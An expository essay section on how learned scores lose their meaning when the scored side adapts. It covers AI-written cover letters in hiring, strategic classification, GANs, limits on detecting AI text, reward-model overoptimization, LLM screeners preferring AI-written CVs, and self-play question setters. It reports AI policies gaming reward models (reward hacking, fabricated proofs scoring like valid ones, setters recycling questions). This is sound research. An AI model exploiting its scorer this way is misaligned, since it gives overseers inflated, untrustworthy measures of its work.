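This resembles muddling, with AI use in the role of gaming ability, because a high score could now come from a careful worker or from one with access to an AI tool. It isn't pooling, because the scores became more spread out. Muddling would also explain why employers kept some of their preference for tailored proposals, although they might have kept it out of habit.

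### Who gets hired when letters stop working

Comparing the market before and after ChatGPT can't isolate the effect of losing the signal, because AI also changed the work itself and the jobs that employers posted. Galdin and Silbert therefore modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT. In their model, each worker has a hidden ability and a hidden cost of doing the job, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. They estimated the distribution of abilities and costs from applications and hiring decisions. The correlation between proposal scores and estimated ability was 0.55. Characteristics visible to employers, such as a worker's reputation on the site, accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability.

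In a simulation of the same market without proposals, which removes the signal completely, employers hired workers from the top fifth of the ability range 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Nobody observed these changes in a real market.

Part of the shift comes from prices. Able workers tended to have somewhat higher costs, perhaps because they had better alternatives. Without proposals, employers relied more on price, which favoured cheaper and less able workers. This is a mild version of Akerlof's problem. The hiring rate for workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost fell by 24%, more than for any other group. Employers as a whole lost nothing, because a 5% fall in wages made up for the weaker hires. Workers lost 4% of their gains from the market, even though they no longer had to write proposals.

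*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025, revised 2026) examines what happened when the site introduced its writing tool, using 5.8 million cover letters for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs between January and September 2023. Only workers on certain membership plans could use the tool, so the researchers compared changes in their letters with changes in other workers' letters. They measured tailoring by the overlap in important words between a letter and the job post.

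Using the tool increased tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations. Workers whose earlier letters had been less tailored gained the most from access, which narrowed the differences that employers had relied on. Access may also have increased a worker's chance of a callback (a private conversation with the employer) by about 5%, but that estimate isn't robust.

After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers couldn't tell which letters came from AI, so workers who still tailored theirs by hand benefited less from doing so. The decline was larger among experienced employers, who may have noticed the change in the letters sooner.

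Employers turned to evidence that is harder to fake. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past work on the site, rose by 22%. This favours established workers over newcomers. The shift may not help employers much in finding able workers if reputation reveals as little about ability as Galdin and Silbert estimate.

Most workers submitted the AI's draft with few or no changes, but editing still seemed to help. When the same worker spent longer editing, the chance of an offer was higher by 0.29 percentage points for each standard deviation of editing time. That difference is about two thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. Since Galdin and Silbert found that extra time on AI-written proposals went with lower tailoring scores, employers may be noticing something those scores don't capture. Another possible explanation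 is that workers edit more when a job suits them.

Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages in the five months after the launch, whereas in Galdin and Silbert's simulation wages fall by 5% and hiring by 1.5%. The two results are compatible because the simulation removes the signal altogether, while the tool wrote only about 17% of the letters after its launch and callbacks still depended on tailoring, though about half as much as before. Employers could also have hired less able workers without hiring fewer people, and neither study directly measures the ability of those hired.

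## When one agent learns to score the other

Employers on Freelancer.com gave tailored cover letters less weight once the letters had become less informative. Screening software could make the same adjustment automatically by retraining on each new batch of hires. The software would then be learning the measure itself, and attempts to push the measure up or down would affect what it learns next.

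### Publishing a rule and retraining it

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a scorer, called Jury, and the person it scores, called Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and can then change the data the rule uses, at a cost. The paper's example is the number of books in a student's home, which correlates strongly with success at school. If a school admitted students on this basis, parents could fill the attic with unread books.

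In the model, acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a family will spend anything less than 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance. Suppose a book costs 0.05 and the school wants students whose families originally owned more than 100 books. If it sets the bar at 100, every family with 61 to 99 books buys enough to reach it. The school does better with a bar of 140, because only families that started with more than 100 books find it worthwhile to make up the difference. The school then admits exactly the students it wants, although many of their families had to buy useless books.

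Jury works out how people will respond, then sets its rule once. A scorer that retrains on past data may never find that rule. Suppose the school starts with a bar of 100 and raises it a little each year, as long as most of the students exactly at the bar turn out to be unqualified. If the numbers of books families start with are spread evenly, the school stops at 120, where half of those students are qualified. It still wrongly admits everyone whose family started with 81 to 100 books. Retraining won't correct this, because no other rule does better on the data the school now sees.

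Researchers call such a rule *performatively stable*, meaning that it is optimal for the data it brings about. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as one case of a wider problem, in which predictions change what they predict. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) proposes *Stackelberg regret* as a better test for a scorer that learns over time. It compares the scorer's average loss with the loss under the best fixed rule, given how people would have responded to that rule instead. The school with a bar of 120 fails this test, since a bar of 140 would have produced no errors.

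Finding the best rule in advance can be very hard. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient, nearly optimal method for cases like the books, where each state has a price that doesn't depend on how someone reached it. They prove that for general costs, even finding an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. They tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using a rough model of what it costs spammers to change their messages. It classified more accurately than a standard method even when there was only a little gaming and the cost model was wrong.

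### Gaming and improvement

Hardt and colleagues judge the scorer by people's original data, so they count every change as gaming. A family that reads its new books gets no more credit than one that leaves them in the attic. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) instead gives each person a hidden qualification, such as the ability to repay a loan, as well as a visible score. This makes it possible to distinguish changes that only raise the score from those that make the person better qualified.

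People tend to choose whichever way of raising their score takes less time. Suppose an applicant can gain ten points on a test with 5 hours of learning tricks or 20 hours of studying. The applicant will learn the tricks, and a higher pass mark will lead to more tricks. Studying becomes the better choice only if the test changes so that the tricks take longer to learn than the material.

The scorer and the scored are often not in a zero-sum game, partly because the scored side can improve. Hardt and colleagues similarly argue that the zero-sum models used in earlier research fit school admissions poorly, because both sides gain when a good student gets into a good college.

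### A scorer and an imitator

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) provides a clear example of a learned measure. It describes training two neural networks against each other in a zero-sum game. The *generator* produces imitations of some kind of data, such as pictures of handwritten digits. The *discriminator* receives both genuine items and imitations, and gives each one a score D between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the item is genuine. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

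The two networks share one objective:

V = (average of log D over genuine items) + (average of log(1 − D) over imitations)

V is high when the discriminator scores genuine items near 1 and imitations near 0. The discriminator is trained to raise V, and the generator is trained to lower it.

To find the best score for an item, let p be its probability among genuine items and p_g its probability among imitations. The item contributes

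p log D + p_g log(1 − D)

to the objective. Raising D slightly adds p/D per unit to the first term and takes p_g/(1 − D) per unit from the second. These are equal when

D = p/(p + p_g).

For example, an item that is four times as common among genuine items as among imitations should score 0.8.

The next step is to put this score back into V. Let m = (p + p_g)/2, the probability of the item in an even mixture of the two kinds. The best score is then p/(2m), so log D = log(p/m) − log 2. Similarly, log(1 − D) = log(p_g/m) − log 2. The two −log 2 terms add up to −log 4, which leaves

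V = −log 4 + KL(p, m) + KL(p_g, m) = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p, p_g).

KL(p, m) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/m) over items drawn from p. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the two KL terms. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the generator does best by copying the genuine distribution exactly. Then p = p_g everywhere, and every item scores 1/2.

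Suppose items differ in only one feature, which 80% of genuine items have. The table shows the best scores as imitations change. Its last column assumes half of all items are genuine.

| Imitations with the feature | Score with the feature | Score without it | V | Items the scorer classifies correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 | 80% |
| 70% | 0.53 | 0.40 | −1.37 | 55% |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.39 | 50% |
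| 100% | 0.44 | 1.00 | −1.24 | 60% |

At 80%, the scores no longer separate imitations from genuine items, so the scorer can only guess. The imitator shouldn't go further, because if every imitation has the feature, as in the last row, the scorer can tell that any item without it is genuine.

Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generator will reach the genuine distribution if both networks are flexible enough, the discriminator finds its best scores at every step, and the generator changes slowly. In practice, developers train the two networks in short, alternating bursts. If the generator trains for too long before the discriminator is updated, it may produce only a few kinds of item. The two networks can also cycle instead of settling.

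### A limit on every detector

Real imitators are rarely perfect, so it matters how well a scorer can distinguish imitations that are only close. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) prove a limit that applies to any detector. They measure the difference between AI text and human text by the *total variation distance* (TV), which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of texts. TV ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

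They measure a detector's performance by its AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of AI texts it catches against the share of human texts it wrongly flags. This equals the chance that a random AI text looks more suspicious to the detector than a random human one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Their bound is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

Both terms come from the shape of the curve. A detector that does no better than chance follows the diagonal, which has an area of 1/2 beneath it. By the definition of TV, the share of AI texts a detector catches can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. The highest possible curve is therefore the diagonal raised by TV and capped at 100%, because no detector can catch more than 100% of AI texts. Raising the diagonal adds TV to the area, and the cap removes a right-angled triangle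 with two sides of length TV, which has an area of TV²/2.

In the example with one feature, TV is 0.6 when 20% of imitations have the feature and 0.1 when 70% do. The limits are

0.5 + 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.92

0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595.

The best detector in the example has AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.55, below both limits. Sadasivan and colleagues show that some pairs of distributions reach the limit, so no general bound based on TV alone can be lower.

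A teacher who wants to catch 90% of AI essays while accusing only 1% of honest students needs a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.89 between AI and human text. Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as language models improve, and found that larger versions of GPT-2 wrote text closer to human text. They could estimate this only crudely, by sorting all words and word fragments into five groups and comparing the sequences of groups.

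*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) offers a more hopeful result. As long as the two distributions differ at all, a detector that sees enough independent samples from one source can identify that source almost perfectly, because the TV between collections of samples approaches 1 as the collections grow. In the one-feature example, with imitations at 70%, the scorer is right 55% of the time when it sees one item and about 88% of the time when it sees 100 independent items from the same source. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that sentences in one document aren't independent, and that a teacher can't ask a student for many essays. A mill is better placed because it receives many loads from each yard.

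### What the scorer can't see

The pooling of scores in a generative adversarial network is a sign of success. Its developers want pictures that look like the genuine ones, and a discriminator that can't tell them apart has done its job. *Pooling is harmless if resembling the genuine article is all that matters, and harmful if a bad item can resemble a good one.*

Whether a seller games the score or improves its goods can depend on how much of an item's true quality the scorer can see. If the mill's cameras photograph only the top of each load, a yard can match good loads by putting clean plate on top. All loads then get the same grade, though some still have bad steel underneath. If the mill could inspect every piece, the yard could match a good load only by sending one. All loads would still get the same grade, but the mill would no longer need it because they would all be good.

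The discriminator's reward also differs from that of the mill's agent. The discriminator does best when its scores are accurate, even though the generator is its opponent. A scorer rewarded only for low scores would have no reason to distinguish genuine items from imitations, and would give everything a zero.

### Reward models that go out of date

Developers of language models also rely on learned scorers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model, called the *policy*, to get high scores from the reward model. The policy's answers change during training, but the reward model often stays the same.

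In the one-feature example, suppose the scorer learned its scores when only 20% of imitations had the feature, and never updates them. An imitator that always includes the feature now outranks the average genuine item. It gets 0.8 every time, while genuine items average 0.68 because a fifth of them lack the feature. The feature might be length, if the better answers in the original comparisons tended to be longer.

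In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) measured how this develops. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model to stand in for people. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the resulting policies with the gold model. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), they found that as the policy moves away from its starting point, the gold score first rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence between the new and old policies, and then declines.

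Larger policies gained less from this training, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about as wide as for smaller ones. A common precaution, penalising the policy for moving away from the original, raised the proxy score for the same amount of movement but did not measurably improve the gold score. The gold model is also a learned scorer, so it may give high scores to some answers that people would dislike.

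### Updating the scorer during training

An obvious remedy is to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Several recent methods do this, and they differ mainly in what the reward model learns from.

The most direct approach is to collect new judgements. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), training pauses at fixed intervals, such as every few hundred steps. The current policy answers the training questions, a more expert model grades the answers, and the reward model learns from those grades before training resumes. If the policy has found a trick that fools the reward model but not the expert, the new grades will expose it. The researchers report that reward models updated this way were generally more robust, and that the exact interval made little difference within a reasonable range.

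Frequent updates don't guarantee stability, though. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model, using choices made by a simulated rater, and updating the policy. With earlier methods of this kind, performance improved for a while and then got much worse. Slower learning could prevent the collapse but reduced performance. A small change to the policy update prevented it without this drawback. Policies trained without a reward model did not perform as well.

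A mechanical check can also supply new information. *Cooper* (2025) trains the policy and reward model together on problems where simple rules can identify correct answers with high precision. It reports less reward hacking and better overall training. Its reward model scored 89.42% on VerifyBench, a benchmark for judging whether answers are correct, but accuracy on a fixed benchmark doesn't establish how accurate the model will remain against a policy that is learning to exploit it. The method also needs answers that rules can check, which are easier to find in mathematics than in essay writing.

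Some methods mainly help the reward model keep up as the policy changes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model the policy's hidden states (the numbers the policy computes internally while it writes) and reports that the resulting reward model resists overoptimisation. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) improves the reward model at each step using a group of the policy's answers. Such training may well help a reward model judge unfamiliar answers. But if the reward model couldn't distinguish a sound argument from a plausible fake to begin with, more examples of both won't help unless something indicates which is which.

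*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) applies generative adversarial networks more literally. A judge learns to estimate the probability that an answer came from a set of reference answers rather than from the current policy, and the policy learns to raise that probability. The method needs no labels saying whether the policy's answers are correct. This is attractive in subjects where nobody can check answers automatically, but a wrong answer can also most easily pass for a reference answer there. Whether the policy has to reason correctly depends on whether the judge checks every step of an argument or responds only to style.

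Developers can also first train the reward model on inputs designed to fool it. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained with such reward models changed less from their starting point, and a language model judge preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training did not significantly improve on a medium amount. Because the judge was itself a language model, it could share some of the reward models' weaknesses.

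Wang and colleagues raise this concern when they suggest that policies and evaluators may converge on shared blind spots. They describe a reward as a compressed version of what people want, in which very different answers can receive the same score. For instance, a reward model might give the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated one, and the fabricated one is easier to write. On this view, updating the scorer helps if the update adds evidence that separates the two. The results so far fit this view but don't test it directly, and most come from the developers of each method.

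Unlike the yard and the mill, these methods also have the advantage of a single developer who controls both models, wants accurate scores, and can slow one model down while the other catches up.

### Screeners that prefer AI-written applications

Most hiring software is not trained against the applicants it screens. An employer may ask a general-purpose language model to compare CVs, and the applicants may have used the same model to write them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested this situation in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*.

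Xu and colleagues started with 2,245 CVs that people in 24 occupations had written before language models became common. Nine language models each rewrote the summary at the top of every CV, using the rest of the document and keeping within a set range of lengths. A model then saw two summaries of the same person, in random order, and chose the one it judged stronger. Xu and colleagues defined self-preference as the rate at which a model chose its own summary minus the rate at which it chose the other. For example, a self-preference of 82% means that the model chose its own summary 91% of the time and the other summary 9% of the time.

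Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries to the human ones, by 26% to 98%. Part of this preference could be justified, since the models may write better summaries, so Xu and colleagues adjusted for features such as length, tone, vocabulary and similarity to the rest of the CV. After the adjustment, the five larger models with reported results still showed self-preferences of 67% to 82%. Eighteen people also compared some of the summaries without knowing who had written them. The three models in this test tended to choose their own summaries even where the people preferred the human-written one.

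The preference was smaller but persisted when the models only polished existing summaries, which is probably closer to what most applicants do. Preferences between AI models were much less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's over its own. None of these preferences was statistically significant when measured against human judgements. "Self-preference" may therefore be partly a preference for a style that several models share.

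To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues gave a model ten CVs, a human and an AI version for each of five candidates, and had it shortlist four. Depending on the occupation, the AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. A real employer would compare different candidates, whose qualifications might outweigh the style of their summaries.

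Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they told the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the second, they added two small models with little self-preference and took a majority vote.

| Model | Original self-preference | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

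The vote looks more effective, but some of the reduction in self-preference may come simply from adding two more votes. If the two small models voted at random, they would overrule the main model a quarter of the time, which alone would cut a self-preference of 82% to 41%. It would also halve any preference for the better summary. The vote is an improvement only if the small models judge quality well, and the reduction in self-preference doesn't show that they do.

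These models all date from around 2024, but newer work has similar findings. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that this preference is independent of candidates' quality. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) alters CVs without changing the candidate's competence, and finds that AI-polished prose and layout are among the changes that make screening least stable.

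An adversarially trained scorer would learn to mark down text that looks like an imitation, whereas these screeners do the opposite. If the yard and the mill used the same model, the mill's agent might similarly favour the yard's descriptions without either firm intending it. In hiring, this muddles the scores, because an applicant's score depends partly on which writing tool they chose. If the favoured tool adds a fixed bonus B and a share a of applicants use it, the tool adds B²a(1 − a) to the variance of the scores, assuming its use is unrelated to quality. The added variance is greatest when half of the applicants use the tool and zero when everyone does. If everyone used it, the bonus would raise all scores equally, but the employer would lose whatever the applicants' own writing had revealed about them.

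## When learning never settles

In the worked model of the yard and the mill, each agent has one best push, whatever the other does. Two learning agents could each find theirs and stop. In many contests, though, the best push depends on what the opponent is doing, so whenever one agent adapts, the other has a reason to adapt again. The agents may then never reach the equilibrium that theory describes.

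### Chasing each other in circles

Suppose the yard can put its clean plate towards the front or the back of a truck, and the mill can point its cameras towards either end. Let y be how far forward the plate is and x how far forward the cameras point, with zero in the middle and negative numbers towards the back. Let the error in the grade, m − q, be xy. The grade is then too high when x and y have the same sign, because the cameras see mostly clean plate, and too low when the signs differ, because they see mostly rust. Neither side loses anything by the act of moving its plate or cameras, and the only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where the grade is accurate.

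Neither agent knows this, so each takes small steps in whatever direction improves its own result. This is *gradient play*. An extra unit of x changes xy by y, so the mill's agent, which wants a low grade, subtracts a multiple of y from x. The yard's agent adds the same multiple of x to y:

new x = x − ηy

new y = y + ηx

where η is the step size. The squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

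(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

because the terms in xy cancel. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance by √1.01. After 100 steps the agents are 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64, times as far from the equilibrium as when they started.

The table follows them from x = 1 and y = 0.

| Step | Cameras (x) | Plate (y) | Error in the grade (xy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.74 | +0.54 |
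| 24 | −0.82 | 0.77 | −0.63 |
| 40 | −0.81 | −0.91 | +0.74 |
| 55 | 0.91 | −0.94 | −0.86 |
| 63 | 1.37 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The cameras start at the front, so the yard moves its plate forward. The mill then turns the cameras to the back, and the plate follows. After 63 steps the agents have completed a circle and are 37% farther from equilibrium. Smaller steps slow this outward spiral but don't reverse it. With η = 0.01, a circle takes about 628 steps and adds 3% to the distance. If the agents learned continuously instead of in steps, they would circle at a constant distance forever. The two networks in a generative adversarial network can cycle for much the same reason.

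Over the first 63 steps, the average error is only −0.03, so a bank that follows the average grade would not see the drift. A buyer who notices at step 8 that grades are half a point too high, and starts subtracting 0.5, will undervalue loads by more than a point at step 24.

### Why the average can be right

Real cameras can't move outwards indefinitely, so this version limits each agent to two choices. The yard covers either the front or the back half of the load with clean plate, and the mill photographs one half. The grade is 10 if the photograph shows clean plate, and otherwise h, the grade the other half deserves. If either agent favours one half, the other agent can exploit that, so in equilibrium both choose at random with even odds. The average grade is then (10 + h)/2.

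That figure is the *value* of the game, the average result each side can guarantee itself whatever the other does. John von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices has one.

In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) showed how a learner can do almost as well as the value of the game without knowing the game in advance. The learner keeps a weight on each option and chooses options with probabilities proportional to their weights. After every round, it multiplies each weight by a fixed number below 1, raised to the power of the loss (scaled between 0 and 1) that the option would have brought, so options that would have done badly are chosen less often.

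After T rounds with n options, the learner's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight by at most

√(2 ln n / T) + ln n / T,

provided that it sets the fixed number to suit T. This excess is its *regret*. With two options, the limit is 0.125 after 100 rounds and 0.012 after 10,000. The equilibrium strategy is itself a fixed strategy, and on average it never loses more than the value, so the best one in hindsight can't lose more either. The mill's agent can thus keep the average grade from ending up much above the value. If the yard's agent learns the same way, it keeps the average from ending up much below.

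None of this shows which strategies the agents are using at any particular time. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied a large family of no-regret learners in continuous time, including smooth versions of gradient play and of Freund and Schapire's method. They proved that if a zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both sides use all their options, almost every path of play keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point.

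The proof uses two facts about the running totals of what each option would have earned. First, if many pairs of learners start from slightly different totals, the volume those totals occupy never changes, so the pairs can't all converge on one point. Second, a certain quantity stays constant along each path, as the distance from the equilibrium does in the smooth version of xy, which stops play from drifting away permanently. The cycling persists even when the two agents use different methods within the family. Play can settle only if the game has only one equilibrium and no agent randomises in it, which Mertikopoulos and colleagues call a fairly restrictive requirement.

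Learning in separate steps of a fixed size makes matters worse. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) note that such learners move away from the equilibrium, although they are commonly said to converge to it. They also prove that when each side has two options, the total regret of gradient play grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The average result can therefore approach the game's value while play moves ever farther from the equilibrium, so low regret is not evidence that a measure has become stable.

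*Even a steady average is informative only if the value of the game depends on true quality.* In the game with the photographs, it does. A yard whose worse half deserves a 2 will average 6 over many loads, and one whose worse half deserves an 8 will average 9. But suppose the mill switches to pass or fail, with 10 for a photograph of clean plate and 0 for anything else. Every yard with enough clean plate to cover half a truck will then average 5, whatever the other half contains. Better learning wouldn't help distinguish these yards, because they all have the same average at equilibrium.

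### The Red Queen problem

A firm usually judges its agent by results against the current opponent, and those can be misleading too. Grades may stay the same because the yard's agent gets better at hiding rust while the mill's gets better at finding it, or because both agents keep dropping old tricks and rediscovering them. Biologists named this problem after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

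Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller encountered it in simulations of co-evolution, where two populations adapt to each other over many generations. In 1995 they proposed a diagnostic test in which current members of one population play against ancestors of the other. The table gives invented results for an agent that is improving along with its opponent, and for one that is cycling through the same strategies in a game like rock-paper-scissors.

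| Opponent | Wins if both are improving | Wins if both are circling |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | 50% | 50% |
| One version back | 60% | 100% |
| Two versions back | 70% | 0% |
| Three versions back | 80% | 50% |

A mill could run this test by saving copies of its own agent and trying them on old loads, but it would need the yard's cooperation to run the yard's old agents. Even an agent that beats every past opponent may lose to a new one. And if the mill's agent beats all earlier versions of the yard's, it has become better at lowering grades, but the lower grades may or may not describe the steel in the load more accurately.

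The circling case requires a *non-transitive* game, in which A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. In 2019, David Balduzzi and colleagues showed how to split a symmetric zero-sum game (one where both players have the same options) into a part that reflects overall skill and a part that is purely circular. Suppose A beats B by 4 points, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 1. If we count each agent as drawing against itself, the average margins are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. The differences between these averages give the skill part, in which A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and A beats C by 2. Subtracting those margins from the actual ones leaves the circular part, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 3.

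In this example the circular part dominates, so an agent that only learns to beat the latest opponent would go from B to A to C and back to B. If the game had only the skill part, training against the latest opponent would be enough, because anything that beat that opponent would be better overall.

### Language models that set each other questions

Some developers now train language models in pairs, where one model writes questions and the other answers them. In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), both start as copies of the same base model. The solver answers each new question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, the answer that training treats as correct. The setter's reward depends on the share p of answers that agree with the label:

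1 − 2|p − ½|

The model that writes the questions gets a reward of 1 if five of the solver's ten answers agree, 0.4 if eight agree and 0 if all ten agree. It loses some of that reward if the question resembles others in the same batch. The solver then trains on questions where between three and seven answers agreed, and it is rewarded for matching the label.

The two models are not strict opponents, because the setter gains most when the solver is evenly split and gains little from a question so hard that every answer is different. This should make cooperation easier than between the yard and the mill. The pair still has the same measurement problem, though, because the training loop measures agreement among the solver's answers and never checks it against correctness, which is the true quality.

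Huang and colleagues checked the labels afterwards, treating Gemini's answers as correct. The table shows the results for a model with 4 billion parameters, which averaged 42.6 on the mathematics benchmarks before training. Each round is 15 training steps for the solver.

| Round | Average score on mathematics benchmarks | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
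| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

In a separate check of 200 questions per round that used GPT-4o's answers as the ground truth, label accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and then 63% over the first three rounds. The two checks give different accuracy levels, and either judge can be wrong, but both show a decline. The filter kept agreement on the training questions between 30% and 70% throughout, so tracking agreement alone would not have revealed the decline.

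Part of that decline happened because the questions got harder, as intended. The solver from the first round got 59% of that round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's. Wrong labels can't fully explain the later collapse, because a smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, started to get worse when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the larger one was still improving at 48.8%. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model on its own output also amplifies its biases and narrows its range. When they had a single model play both roles, the labels were less accurate in every round, and performance peaked after the first round.

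*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) followed the same method for longer. By the fifth round, the average mathematics score had fallen to 42.9, close to its starting level. The setter's questions had also become more repetitive, with GPT-4o classifying 71% of new questions as equivalent to an earlier one at first and 84% later. R-Zero's penalty missed this because it compares only the wording of questions within one batch. The setter can therefore reuse questions from earlier batches, or turn a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into the same puzzle about cars and wheels.

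In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), Yu, Liang and colleagues report another push of this kind. The variety of two-word phrases in R-Zero's questions dropped sharply during the first 50 steps, then recovered as the questions grew far longer. Longer questions naturally contain more different phrases. The questions also became harder for a fixed model to answer, but Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the added length.

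### Playing solvers against old questions

Li and colleagues modified R-Zero by giving the setter a memory of its past questions. A small model translates each question into a program that solves it, and the setter loses reward when the new program resembles old ones, so questions with different stories but the same method count as repeats. The solver also keeps practising on some old questions. With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model improved for five rounds and reached 52.6, compared with 49.6 without the memory penalty.

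They then ran essentially the same diagnostic as Cliff and Miller. The table shows the percentage of questions each version of the solver answered correctly, again using GPT-4o's answers as the ground truth. Italics mark the solver that the setter was training against when it produced those questions.

| Questions from | Untrained solver | After round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
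| Round 1 | *47.5* | 55.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 60.5 |
| Round 2 | 44.0 | *50.5* | 54.0 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Round 3 | 46.5 | 47.5 | *49.5* | 51.5 | 53.0 | 56.5 |
| Round 4 | 40.0 | 43.5 | 44.0 | *48.0* | 51.5 | 51.0 |
| Round 5 | 39.0 | 41.0 | 39.5 | 43.0 | *47.0* | 50.5 |

The current pairings stay between 47% and 51% even though both sides improved. The final solver beats the untrained one by 10 to 13 points on every set of questions, and every solver does worse on the last set than on the first. Each set contains only 200 questions, so differences of a few points between neighbouring cells could be random, but the overall pattern is too consistent to be chance.

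Other studies give mixed evidence on how common stagnation is. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also finds that, early in training, question-setters stop producing anything functionally new, and that standard measures of word variety don't reveal it. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models on questions about images, reports that a model with 8 billion parameters was still improving in its fifth round. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the accuracy of self-generated labels rose over three rounds, so accuracy doesn't always fall when a model labels its own data, though this method starts with some correctly labelled data. Most of these experiments use small models and run for only a few rounds, so they provide little evidence about agents that would adapt to each other for years.

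### Making the learners settle

Several changes can stop two learners from circling, though each assumes something about the game or about who controls the agents.

One remedy is to use the average of past strategies instead of the latest one. Freund and Schapire show that the averaged strategy comes close to guaranteeing the value of the game. In the xy example, the cameras' average position over the first circle is almost exactly zero, which is the equilibrium. But averaging assumes that the game stays the same. If a new kind of scrap arrives or the yard finds a new place to hide rust, the average consists mostly of strategies learned before the change.

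Another is to look ahead. Each agent works out where both would be after an ordinary step, then takes its real step from the original position using the direction that would be best at the predicted one. In the xy example this gives

new x = x − η(y + ηx)

new y = y + η(x − ηy)

and each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴. With η = 0.1, the distance shrinks to 0.61 of its original size after 100 steps, where ordinary gradient play would increase it to 1.64. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) applies forward-looking updates to Freund and Schapire's kind of learner. The improvement requires both agents to look ahead. If only the mill's agent does, the two keep circling at roughly the same distance. Each also has to predict the other's next step, which is much easier for a developer who owns both models than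 for two rival firms.

Penalising extreme strategies also helps. Suppose each agent's penalty is 0.1 times the square of its distance from zero. With η = 0.1, the agents' joint distance from the equilibrium falls to 22% of its original size in 100 steps. The effort of pushing has a similar effect in the worked model, so grades may be less stable, as well as less accurate, when pushing takes no effort. A steep enough penalty on one agent alone can be sufficient. But the penalty here pulls the agents towards zero, which happens to be the equilibrium. If the equilibrium were elsewhere, they would settle away from it.

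*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes a related remedy for language models. If the solver becomes too predictable, it either always solves a given problem or never does, which leaves the setter few problems of intermediate difficulty to learn from. A training method that preserved some randomness in the solver's answers avoided this. The paper suggests that other methods would need to reward randomness or penalise moving away from the original model.

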